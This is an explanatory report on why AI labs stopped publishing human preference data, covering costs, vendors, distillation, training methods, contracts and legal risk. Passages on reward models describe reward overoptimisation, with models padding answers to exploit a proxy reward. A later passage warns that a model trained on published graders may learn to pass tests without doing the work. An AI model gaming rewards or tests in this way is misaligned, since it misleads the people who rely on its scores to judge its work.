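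These grades are one person's judgement, and the survey has at least one error. Chalkidis wonders how OpenAI's customers could have ranked responses without training, but the customers only supplied prompts, and hired labellers ranked the responses. The overall decline is visible in the table above even without the grades.

### The index that scores companies on disclosure

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, part of a series that began in 2023. Companies could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

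That fall probably overstates the change. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. They made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for some companies, including Anthropic. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from companies writing such reports and disclosing new facts in them.

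The scores within 2025 are better evidence. Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, including the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions companies give the people who produce it, how companies pay and protect those people, and whether any third party has direct access to the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points. At least one company earned all 34, so the standards can be met. But the indicators also cover pretraining data, computing power and energy, so a low score doesn't measure secrecy about preference data in particular.

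Companies that released model weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 for disclosure, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are far more influential, averaged 30. The pattern seems to have continued into 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August, and none included the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

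### Why silence is weak evidence of motive

A missing dataset doesn't show why a company withheld it. Wan and colleagues generally awarded the point if a company made clear that a contract barred it from disclosing the information. OpenAI and Anthropic scored three points or fewer out of 34, so they can't have earned many this way. They may still have had such contracts and preferred not to discuss them.

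Chalkidis thinks secrecy is a possible reason the descriptions got shorter, but puts more weight on three others. Developers became more interested in reasoning, images and agents, and wrote about those instead. They may have had nothing new to report about human feedback. They were also replacing much of that feedback with AI feedback and with automatic checks on mathematics and code.

All three could explain why a paper says less about preference data. They do not explain why the data stayed private even when papers described it at length, as the InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers did. Chalkidis attributes this to competition, calling the lack of releases "very much expected" from companies that treat data as valuable private property. That is his interpretation of the companies' interests. The clearest statement from a lab is still OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4, which cites both competition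 and safety as reasons.

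## What is preference data worth to a lab's competitors?

The competitive explanation is that publishing preference data gives rivals something they would otherwise have to pay for. Lambert notes that in academic studies, preference labels made by models do about as well as human ones, yet frontier labs still treat their human preference data as a lasting competitive advantage. He observes those labs from outside, though he has bought such data himself. Whether the labs are right depends on what a rival could do with the data and how long it stays useful.

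### What a rival could learn

The prompts are probably the easiest part of a preference dataset to reuse. The responses come from one model, but a rival can generate new responses to the same prompts with its own model and have people judge them. Good prompts are hard to find. Lambert writes that, apart from preferences, labs now use human labour mainly to write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and to produce tasks at the limit of what models can do. A rival reading a lab's recent prompts would also see what the lab was working on, and perhaps where its model still failed.

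Expert judgements are also valuable to a rival. When a tax lawyer picks the sounder of two plausible memos, the choice reflects expertise that the rival would otherwise have to hire someone to provide. The rival can train a reward model directly on such choices, as Meta did with Anthropic's public comparisons.

With enough of the labellers' choices, a rival could also infer the annotation guidelines. Suppose a dataset has thousands of pairs of responses that are about equally long and accurate, but only one response in each pair tells the user to see a doctor. If labellers choose that one 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score about 1.4 higher, since ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4. If a similar warning about car repairs makes no difference to the score, the guidelines probably ask for special caution in medicine. A statistician could estimate many such effects at once, for length,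 refusals, jokes or cited sources. Changes between monthly batches could show which behaviour the lab was trying to alter before the new model came out.

None of the labs has described a rival using preference data to infer how a model is meant to behave, and such inferences could be wrong because labellers' choices reflect their habits as well as their instructions. For instance, OpenAI's labellers in 2019 favoured copied sentences, and a rival studying that data could have mistaken the habit for a policy. A rival can also learn much of the intended behaviour of a model already on sale by using it, so preference data would reveal most about a model still in development.

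### The price of a million comparisons

Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study comparing human feedback with AI feedback, estimated $0.67, based on a typical example length of 304 words and Google Cloud's classification rate of $0.11 per 50 words. That figure leaves out the cost of training labellers and any extra pay for experts.

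Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. A lawyer would earn $100 for a comparison that takes 15 minutes, and the lab would pay more because the vendor takes a share. Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals such as lawyers and doctors, pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's finances. At that ratio, the lab would pay about $150 per comparison.

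The last column below is an estimate. It multiplies each price by a million and ignores discounts, discarded work and the lab's own staff.

| Who judges | Basis | Price per comparison | A million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Lambert, 2026 | Under $0.01 | Under $10,000 |
| A non-expert | *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | $0.67 | $670,000 |
| A typical paid labeller | Lambert, 2026 | $1 to $10, sometimes more | $1 million to $10 million, or more |
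| A lawyer | Advertised pay, 15 minutes each, plus the vendor's share | $150 | $150 million |

At Lambert's prices, the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost roughly $1.4 million to $14 million today. Anthropic's public set of about 162,000 would cost between $162,000 and $1.6 million.

Buying preference data takes time as well as money. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, though not all would be usable. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the task, so the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones. Vendors are short of good labellers and favour clients with large budgets or famous names. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. A free dataset would save a competitor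 the fee and some of this waiting.

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects, in *Closed-API vs Open-source continues*, that companies were paying the vendor Surge AI between $100,000 and $1 million for an RLHF dataset on a specific task. He thought few of them were likely to share data at that price. He also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had spent $10 million or more on data. A few months later, in Interconnects' *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, he expected half the companies in the field to do everything they could to protect their advantage. These posts are forecasts, and Lambert then worked at Hugging Face, which wanted open data. But they show that people in the field were already explaining secrecy by cost and competition when the early releases were ending.

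Getting $10 million of data for free would help a small developer a lot, but another frontier lab would hardly notice the saving, because it can buy ordinary comparisons itself. Anthropic, for example, plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to its filing for its share sale (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### What labs spend on human data

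Labs spend far more on human data overall than these estimates for comparisons suggest. Mercor, a data vendor, took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or some $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

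Human data may cost more than the computing used in final training runs. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimated that the leading labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's top models. The comparison makes data look more expensive relative to computing than it is, because it sets the vendors' revenue from all their customers against the final training runs of a few models, and leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres.

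Comparisons may account for only a small part of this spending. Vendors also sell demonstrations, evaluations and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. None of these totals lists preference data separately, so they can't show what a lab's comparisons are worth. A lab may also pay a lot for data that would be of little use to a competitor.

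A price for exclusive access would be better evidence, and some buyers appear to pay one. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a work task. It also mentions reports of deals for exclusive rights to data. Exclusivity is only worth paying for if a rival could use the same records. However, the reports are secondhand and concern newer kinds of data than the chatbot comparisons of 2022.

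### When a vendor joins a competitor

A vendor sees a lab's prompts, instructions and schedule. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, for $14.3 billion. It also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key staff. Customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that some of their business went to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March to more than $450 million in September.

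The customers may have left because they feared Meta would find out what they were training their models to do. But they might also have disliked paying a company that a rival half owns, or doubted that the vendor would deliver on time after losing its founder. Their reported reaction is good evidence that labs guard their current work from competitors. It is weaker evidence about finished datasets, because a vendor's owner might learn about a product months before its launch.

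A security breach at Mercor in 2026 raised similar worries. Attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). In July, 茄子 reported that Meta had still not resumed the work. The attackers may have obtained details of the labs' training methods, but they also exposed personal data, and a class action over the breach affects more than 40,000 people. The exposure of personal data alone could have led Meta to suspend its work with Mercor.

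Labs tolerate some risk of exposure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor, although each would presumably like to know what the others are buying. They rely on the vendors' assurances. Lambert notes in another Interconnects newsletter post, *Futures of the data foundry business model*, that vendors claim not to reuse data across contracts.

American labs also share suppliers with their Chinese competitors. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, have criticised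 Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

If a rival can hire the same vendor, and perhaps the same lawyers, it can get expert judgements of similar quality even if no lab publishes its data. This weakens the case for keeping expert judgements secret, but not the case for protecting a lab's own prompts and instructions, which a rival can't buy unless the vendor breaks confidentiality.

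### Copying a model from its outputs

Rivals can also learn directly from a lab's model through distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to a stronger model, filters the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Lambert describes this as common practice among developers of open-weight models, who often use answers from closed commercial models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

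Distillation gets around secrecy about preference data because the lab's finished model already behaves as that data trained it to. If the lab's labellers rewarded caution about medicines, its model will tend to give cautious answers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers to make it cautious too, without using any comparisons. The rival can also ask the lab's model which of two responses is better. A million such judgements would cost less than $10,000 at the price in the table above.

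A rival that distills a lab's model sees neither the responses that labellers rejected nor how often labellers disagreed. It also has to supply its own prompts, and Lambert calls choosing good ones crucial. As a rule of thumb, he describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and AI preferences as consistent but more biased, so a rival that relies on a model's judgements will also copy its systematic errors. And a rival can distill only a model it has access to, usually one the lab has already released.

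Withholding comparisons therefore protects only part of a lab's advantage, mainly its prompts and its data for unreleased models. It still makes commercial sense. A lab loses almost nothing by keeping the files private, so even a small benefit to rivals is a reason not to publish them.

### Data without the team that collected it

Preference data might be worth less to a rival than its price suggests. Comparisons collected on one model transfer imperfectly to another, because the two models make different mistakes. Knowing how to collect and use the data may also matter more than having any particular batch.

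When Lambert was at Hugging Face, the company bought preference data on responses from its own models. He recalls in Interconnects that the team hoped to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week, but wasn't ready to make good use of the data and got no meaningful gains on its evaluations. In the last weeks it was still collecting comparisons of responses from models it had little confidence in. Another lab's data would presumably have suited Hugging Face's models less well than data on their own responses. Lambert thinks few organisations can make full use of human data, and that buyers probably waste millions of dollars on data that they never use to train a final model.

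Even experienced buyers have trouble telling good data from bad. Chinese developers now run ablations on the data they buy, according to 虎嗅网, training a model with and without a dataset to see whether it helps. They blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. A rival would have to run similar tests on a published dataset, though it wouldn't have paid for the data.

These difficulties make a release less useful to most rivals, but they apply least to other frontier labs, which have the staff and software to use the data and can afford to collect their own. The small developers that would save the most money are often the least able to use the data. In 2023, public comparisons gave Meta a head start on Llama 2, but it still had to collect its own, which suggests that a release would help a capable rival without replacing its own data collection.

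### Why not release old data?

If labs keep preference data secret mainly because of competition, they should have less reason to do so as the data ages. Lambert warns that comparisons often go stale if a team can't use them in its training pipeline straight away. OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT are more than four years old and rank responses from models of the GPT-3 generation. Lambert writes that within one or two years of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, language models had become far better than people at generating answers. A company building a chatbot in 2026 would learn little about improving it from old choices between weaker answers.

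A lab could therefore publish after, say, three years, though it would still have some competitive reasons to refuse. A prompt doesn't go out of date with the model that first answered it, so a lab may still be training on prompts from 2022. If its current guidelines grew out of old ones, old choices would reveal something about the present product. A lab may also worry that one release would lead people to expect more. But it could remove any prompts still in use, or publish only a sample of the comparisons.

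Llama 2 is a useful test of the competitive explanation because neither customers' privacy nor a wish to hide the chatbot's behaviour explains well why Meta withheld its preference comparisons. Meta had collected them by July 2023, and Chalkidis found none of them public two years later. If competition were the only obstacle, labs would have reason to release old datasets a few years after the products, and the comparisons for both Llama 2 and InstructGPT would be old enough to release by now.

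Competition may well explain why a lab keeps new comparisons private, but it is a much weaker explanation after the model has been replaced, so something else must be keeping at least some of the old data private. Vendors' standard terms often forbid publication, and contracts don't lapse when a model becomes obsolete. Inertia could also keep old data private. Before Meta could publish 1.4 million comparisons, someone would have to check them for personal details and unsafe content and get the company's lawyers to approve the release, and Meta would get little in return.

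## Did new training methods make old-style releases less useful?

Labs may also have stopped releasing comparisons because they were no longer central to training. Developers learned that preference data works best on the model it came from, models took over much of the labelling, and labs began training on tasks that software can check. If this explanation is right, nobody had to decide to keep anything secret.

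### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from responses that one version of a language model wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model, which starts to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

Suppose a model's early answers run from 50 to 150 words. Labellers choose a 150-word answer over a 50-word one 73% of the time, because the short ones leave things out. A simple reward model could fit this by adding one point for every 100 words, since a one-point difference gives 73% in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training against that reward model makes the answers longer. Once they reach 400 words, the reward model scores them two points above 200-word answers and predicts that labellers would choose them 88% of the time. But labellers may dislike the padding and usually choose the 200-word answer. Another million comparisons of answers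 between 50 and 150 words wouldn't correct the error, because none of them would include a 400-word answer.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states this argument mathematically. Unless a reward model can reproduce human judgement exactly, the version that best fits judgements of the starting model's responses is generally not the one that best fits judgements of the trained model's responses, even with unlimited data.

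Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiments needed too many labels for human judges to supply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained other reward models on its choices. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and then falls. The problem is also hard to detect from the reward models themselves. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found them overconfident about responses slightly unlike their training data. These are probably the first new responses a language model will produce during training.

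The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the model changes, as Anthropic did in 2022. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those whose responses the current model would be likely to write. This beat standard RLHF on both summaries and chatbot answers. However, the weights depend on how probable each response was under the model that wrote it, so someone who has the comparisons but not that model can't calculate them.

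### What RewardBench 2 found

How much a mismatch harms results in practice is a separate question. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, an early 8-billion-parameter version of AI2's Tulu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table leaves out three reward models that they had deliberately spoiled with reversed labels.

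| Reward model built from | Comparisons it learned from | Benchmark score | Language model's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu collection | 49.8 to 60.0 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork collections | 64.8 to 68.7 | 59.8 to 60.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork collection | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu collection | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork collections | 71.9 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 55.8 |

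The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, hardly improved the language model. It started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had made from the same pretrained model that AI2 used for Tulu, so even a difference in post-training was enough to make the reward model a poor match for the language model. A Tulu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 raised the language model's average score to 60.2. The Llama-based reward models did very well at picking the best of 16 finished answers, a task that doesn't change the language model.

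Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, cites it in his textbook as evidence that preference data should come from the model being trained. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because Malik and colleagues varied the reward model's starting model and training prompts but did not separately test the source of the compared responses. The Tulu collection contains responses from many different models.

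The finished reward model transferred badly. Reward models trained on comparisons from the Tulu collection led to an average score of 56.4 when built on Llama and about 60 when built on Tulu. The Skywork collection, assembled from existing public datasets, raised the average by three to four points on its own, even though its prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model rather than the model itself, and developers can only do that with access to the comparisons. Public preference data therefore loses some of its value when used with another model, but this experiment suggests that it keeps a good deal.

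### Principles in place of labels

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes training an assistant to be harmless using AI feedback and no human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them.

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. The researchers give it a red-team prompt. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented hacking app. The researchers ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking the wifi. They repeat the critique and revision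 four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The fine-tuned model next writes two responses to each red-team prompt, and a separate model chooses between them according to one of the principles. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers record the probability the judging model assigns to each choice, so a label may be "70% A" instead of just "A". They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both sets. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

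People still supplied all the helpfulness labels and 42,496 of the red-team prompts. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers, but not the people who made the older labels, to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one.

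Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also presented the method as more transparent. They wrote that human labels often stay private, and that even public ones reveal little about a developer's aims because nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of choices. A reader can learn what Anthropic intended faster from 16 principles than from the labels. But researchers can analyze labels statistically, which can reveal preferences that the developer never intended.

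Anthropic has since made its principles much more prominent. It published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in full under a licence that lets anyone reuse it without permission. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to produce training conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses.

The constitution does not include those conversations, responses or rankings. It also doesn't show how often the judging model misapplied a principle or how much human preference data Anthropic still uses. Anthropic notes that some models for specialised uses don't entirely fit the constitution.

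Publishing principles without labels doesn't show how a judging model applied them. Two models asked to choose the less harmful answer to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller might disagree, with one choosing a refusal and the other a correct dose with a warning. Assistants trained on their choices would behave differently, although the published principle was the same. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, also cites research showing that models prefer their own responses to those of other models. An outsider could look for such a bias in the rankings but not in the constitution.

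### Tasks that software can check

Developers have added a kind of training that may need no preference labels. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three main methods of post-training: imitating example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, a model attempts a task and software checks the result. Barber and Denain describe the environments for such tasks as central to training at frontier labs.

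For a mathematics problem, the record can be as small as a question and its answer. Work that takes many steps needs much more. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, an essay published by the open-model developer Open Athena, explains that pretraining uses documents while post-training uses tasks, and that a task for reinforcement learning has four parts. If the task is to fix an accounting program that rounds tax incorrectly, they are:

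- **A world:** the faulty version of the program and all the other software it needs, preserved so that every attempt starts from the same point.
- **An intent:** the request, perhaps taken from a customer's bug report.
- **Tools:** a way to read and change the code and run the program.
- **A grader:** tests that pass only if the program now rounds correctly.

A comparison is just text, so it will still be readable in ten years. A task needs computing power to run, and it can stop working if a software package it depends on is no longer available online.

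Hall uses SWE-bench, an evaluation dataset of programming tasks, to show how hard it is to recover all four parts from old records. Its makers collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem and came with a change to the tests. The makers couldn't get about 80% of those to run properly, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 Python developers, who checked 1,699 of the tasks and flagged more than two-thirds for vague requests, unfair tests or other serious faults. OpenAI published 500 as "Verified", but a later audit found that about a sixth of these were broken too.

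Training tasks are easy to build for software, because programmers already save old versions, describe faults and write tests. Few other workers leave such records. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, with a lot of human labour. *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, a catalogue from the data vendor Surge AI, offers tasks set in the systems companies use for everyday work. Publishers of such tasks might need permission from the owners of the software and documents inside them. Publishing the grader is also risky, because a model trained on the tests may learn to pass them without doing the work.

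Sharing is still possible. The company Prime Intellect runs a community hub for reinforcement learning environments, which its staff describe in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the open Marin project has published everything needed to reproduce its Snowball model, including its post-training. But it adds that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public, and that other new labs have bought closed datasets from brokers and built private training systems.

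### Where the explanation falls short

The timing makes it hard to attribute the end of these releases to new training methods. Human comparisons were still central to InstructGPT and Llama 2, but OpenAI and Meta withheld that data. Constitutional AI appeared between those two projects, but it replaced only the human labels for harmlessness. Lambert dates the push to scale up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to late 2024 and 2025, well after the early releases had ended. Anthropic published its 2022 comparisons even though it was already replacing the models behind them every week, so it evidently didn't think data had to be current to be worth sharing.

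Labs also still pay for human judgement. Lambert writes that AI feedback has clearly not replaced human data completely, and recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback but expect to add human feedback as their operations grow. Some of the human work has moved elsewhere. For example, Surge AI's catalogue includes tasks with reference answers written by experts in the field.

Labs don't routinely publish the newer kinds of data either, so a loss of interest in comparisons doesn't fully explain why they stopped releasing data. Cost is a good reason to keep complicated environments private, but much of the new data is as simple to share as the old. A rubric, for example, is a list of criteria for judging answers to a single prompt. Lambert prints one for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The criteria include giving exactly five artefacts, each from a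 different culture and period. A model can mark answers against such a list, and the whole record fits on a page.

Model-made comparisons should be even easier to release, since they cost little to produce and there are no labellers' identities to protect. The public repository for *Constitutional AI* contains principles, example prompts, sample responses and evaluation questions, but the paper does not list the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons among the repository's contents. Outsiders could easily make their own, as Anthropic may have reasoned, but those comparisons would record a different model's judgements and wouldn't show what Anthropic's assistant had learned from.

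## How do vendor contracts and the risk of lawsuits discourage release?

Lambert writes that data vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from open-sourcing the preference data they buy, and that this ban can be in the fine print. A lab's lawyers may still worry about releasing data that no vendor controls, because a public record of a model's training data can help someone sue the lab.

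### What buyers may do with their labels

Scale AI's standard contract, the *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), gives customers ownership of the "output", the work they have paid for, but bars them from publishing it without Scale's written consent. Customers may share the output with their own customers and partners but not with other unaffiliated organisations, so a lab might have to make a university its partner before sending it any comparisons.

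These restrictions continue after the contract ends. A customer who breaks them could owe Scale for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the agreement otherwise excludes. Scale caps its own liability at six months' fees but does not cap the customer's. Scale may use the customer's materials and the finished labels to improve its products, including its machine learning models.

Customers can negotiate with Scale, which can consent to a release. An order form overrides Scale's standard terms where the two conflict, and the standard terms don't cover orders placed under a separately signed agreement. A lab that spends tens of millions of dollars with Scale has presumably signed such an agreement, but outsiders don't know what it allows. The standard terms also make order forms confidential, so a lab under similar terms might be reluctant to say publicly that its contract prevents a release.

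Under another vendor's template contract, Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), the buyer's rights can depend on one word in the statement of work, which describes each job. If the statement calls the labels "assigned", the buyer owns the copyright. If it calls them "licensed", or is unclear, Appen or its suppliers keep the rights and the buyer may distribute copies only within its own group of companies. A research team that overlooked the distinction when ordering could discover years later that it had no right to publish the labels.

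Anthropic's own terms for suppliers, the *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), are much more favourable to the buyer. Anthropic owns whatever a contractor creates for it, and gets a permanent licence to distribute anything in the work that the contractor already owned. The contractor must also cover the cost if a third party sues Anthropic for infringement over the work. The agreement has a clause on crowd work, so it may well apply to some labelling, although a large vendor could have negotiated different terms.

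| Standard terms | Who owns the labels | May the buyer publish them? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2024 | The buyer | Only with Scale's written consent |
| Appen, 2021, "licensed" work (the default) | Appen or its suppliers | No |
| Appen, 2021, "assigned" work | The buyer | The ownership terms allow it |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic | The ownership terms allow it |

Even Anthropic's terms bar each side from making public statements about the agreement without the other's written approval. Anthropic could publish a set of comparisons but still need the vendor's permission to explain the deal under which it bought them. Researchers would want that explanation because pay and working conditions affect how carefully people label.

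### What labellers have to keep secret

Labellers know a lot about how labs want their models to behave, but their employers' contracts with the labs keep most of them from talking about it. Scale promises to share a customer's confidential information only with people who need it, and to bind those people in writing to confidentiality terms at least as strict as its own. Anthropic requires its suppliers to do the same with their staff and subcontractors. It also forbids suppliers from sharing its confidential information with other large language model developers without its consent.

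A labeller who gave a researcher a copy of the annotation guidelines would normally break a confidentiality agreement. This removes one way outsiders might have learned what labs reward. But the agreements protect the lab, which can waive them, so they don't explain why labs themselves publish so little. A lab that publishes has to protect its labellers' identities, but it can replace their names with numbers, as Anthropic did with its red-team data in 2022.

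### How a published dataset can help a plaintiff

A court might find it lawful for a lab to train on copyrighted text and still object to the lab publishing it. Suppose a labeller pastes a magazine article into a prompt and asks for a summary, and both responses repeat whole paragraphs of it. Training on this record makes copies inside the company, while publishing it distributes the article to anyone who wants it.

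American courts haven't yet settled even whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books without consent. A federal judge in California ruled that Meta's training on 13 authors' books without their consent was fair use. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In November two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits against the companies behind the chatbot Grok, alleging that the books used in training were pirated, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

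Books matter mostly for pretraining, but Reddit text also appears in early alignment datasets. OpenAI's summary comparisons from 2020 consist largely of Reddit posts and summaries of them. In 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the Dublin research group AIAL. A company lawyer asked to approve the release of OpenAI's dataset today would probably be much more cautious.

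Publishing training data increases a company's legal risk most before a suit begins, because plaintiffs in the United States generally have to allege specific facts before they can demand internal documents. An author who can search a public dataset for passages from their novel may find those facts quickly, rather than having to get the model to reproduce the passages or wait for a leak. Secrecy offers less protection once a case is under way, because judges can order the company to hand over records, as one ordered OpenAI to do with ChatGPT conversations.

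Publishing alignment data also creates legal risks beyond copyright. A prompt may describe a named neighbour's illness, and publishing it would raise questions of privacy and data-protection law. Records of harmful outputs could also be used against a lab in court. If labellers mark 40 responses in March as recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and the lab launches the model in May, a user who follows similar advice in June could cite the records as evidence that the lab knew about the problem. The lab could use the same records to show that it was training the model to stop. Its lawyers can't be sure which argument a jury would accept, so they have reason to advise against publishing.

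Regulators could use such records too. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand a company's documents even if the company has published nothing. But a public archive of a model's failures could give the commission, or an agency in another country, a reason to open an inquiry.

Some evidence suggests that these fears affect what developers disclose. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, by the research group EleutherAI and its co-authors, reports that people commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason developers now share less about their training datasets. It says this of public-interest developers as well as companies, which suggests that commercial secrecy isn't the only reason. But the paper is mainly about copyrighted text collected without permission, and most human comparisons are text that somebody paid for or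 that a model wrote, so the fear is probably weaker for them.

Companies seldom say that they fear being sued. OpenAI has come closest in its lobbying. In December 2025 its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Gray pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders. The rule would also have told potential plaintiffs whether their works had been used, which is the fact they most need.

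### What California and the EU require

Two disclosure laws now apply to alignment data. California passed its training-data transparency act in 2024, and developers had to comply by January 1, 2026. The act, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (State of California, 2024), covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and counts fine-tuning as training. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including developers of open-weight models, to publish a summary of its training content. *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (European Commission, 2025) applies this requirement to every stage of training and mentions alignment by name.

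| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points, which may be a general range | One of three very broad ranges for each type of content |
| Labels | The types of labels used | No specific question |
| Data from third parties | Sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data | For most private datasets, a general description, with names only if already public |
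| Individual records | Not required | Not required |
| Penalty | None in the act itself | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither California's law nor the EU AI Act requires a lab to publish any comparisons. California asks for a "high-level summary". The European Commission decided that requiring details of specific data and works would go beyond what the AI Act means by a summary. It also wanted to protect confidential information about how companies curate their data, and it doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources. That mix would be useful to alignment researchers, who might want to know how much of the training rewarded helpfulness and how much rewarded refusals.

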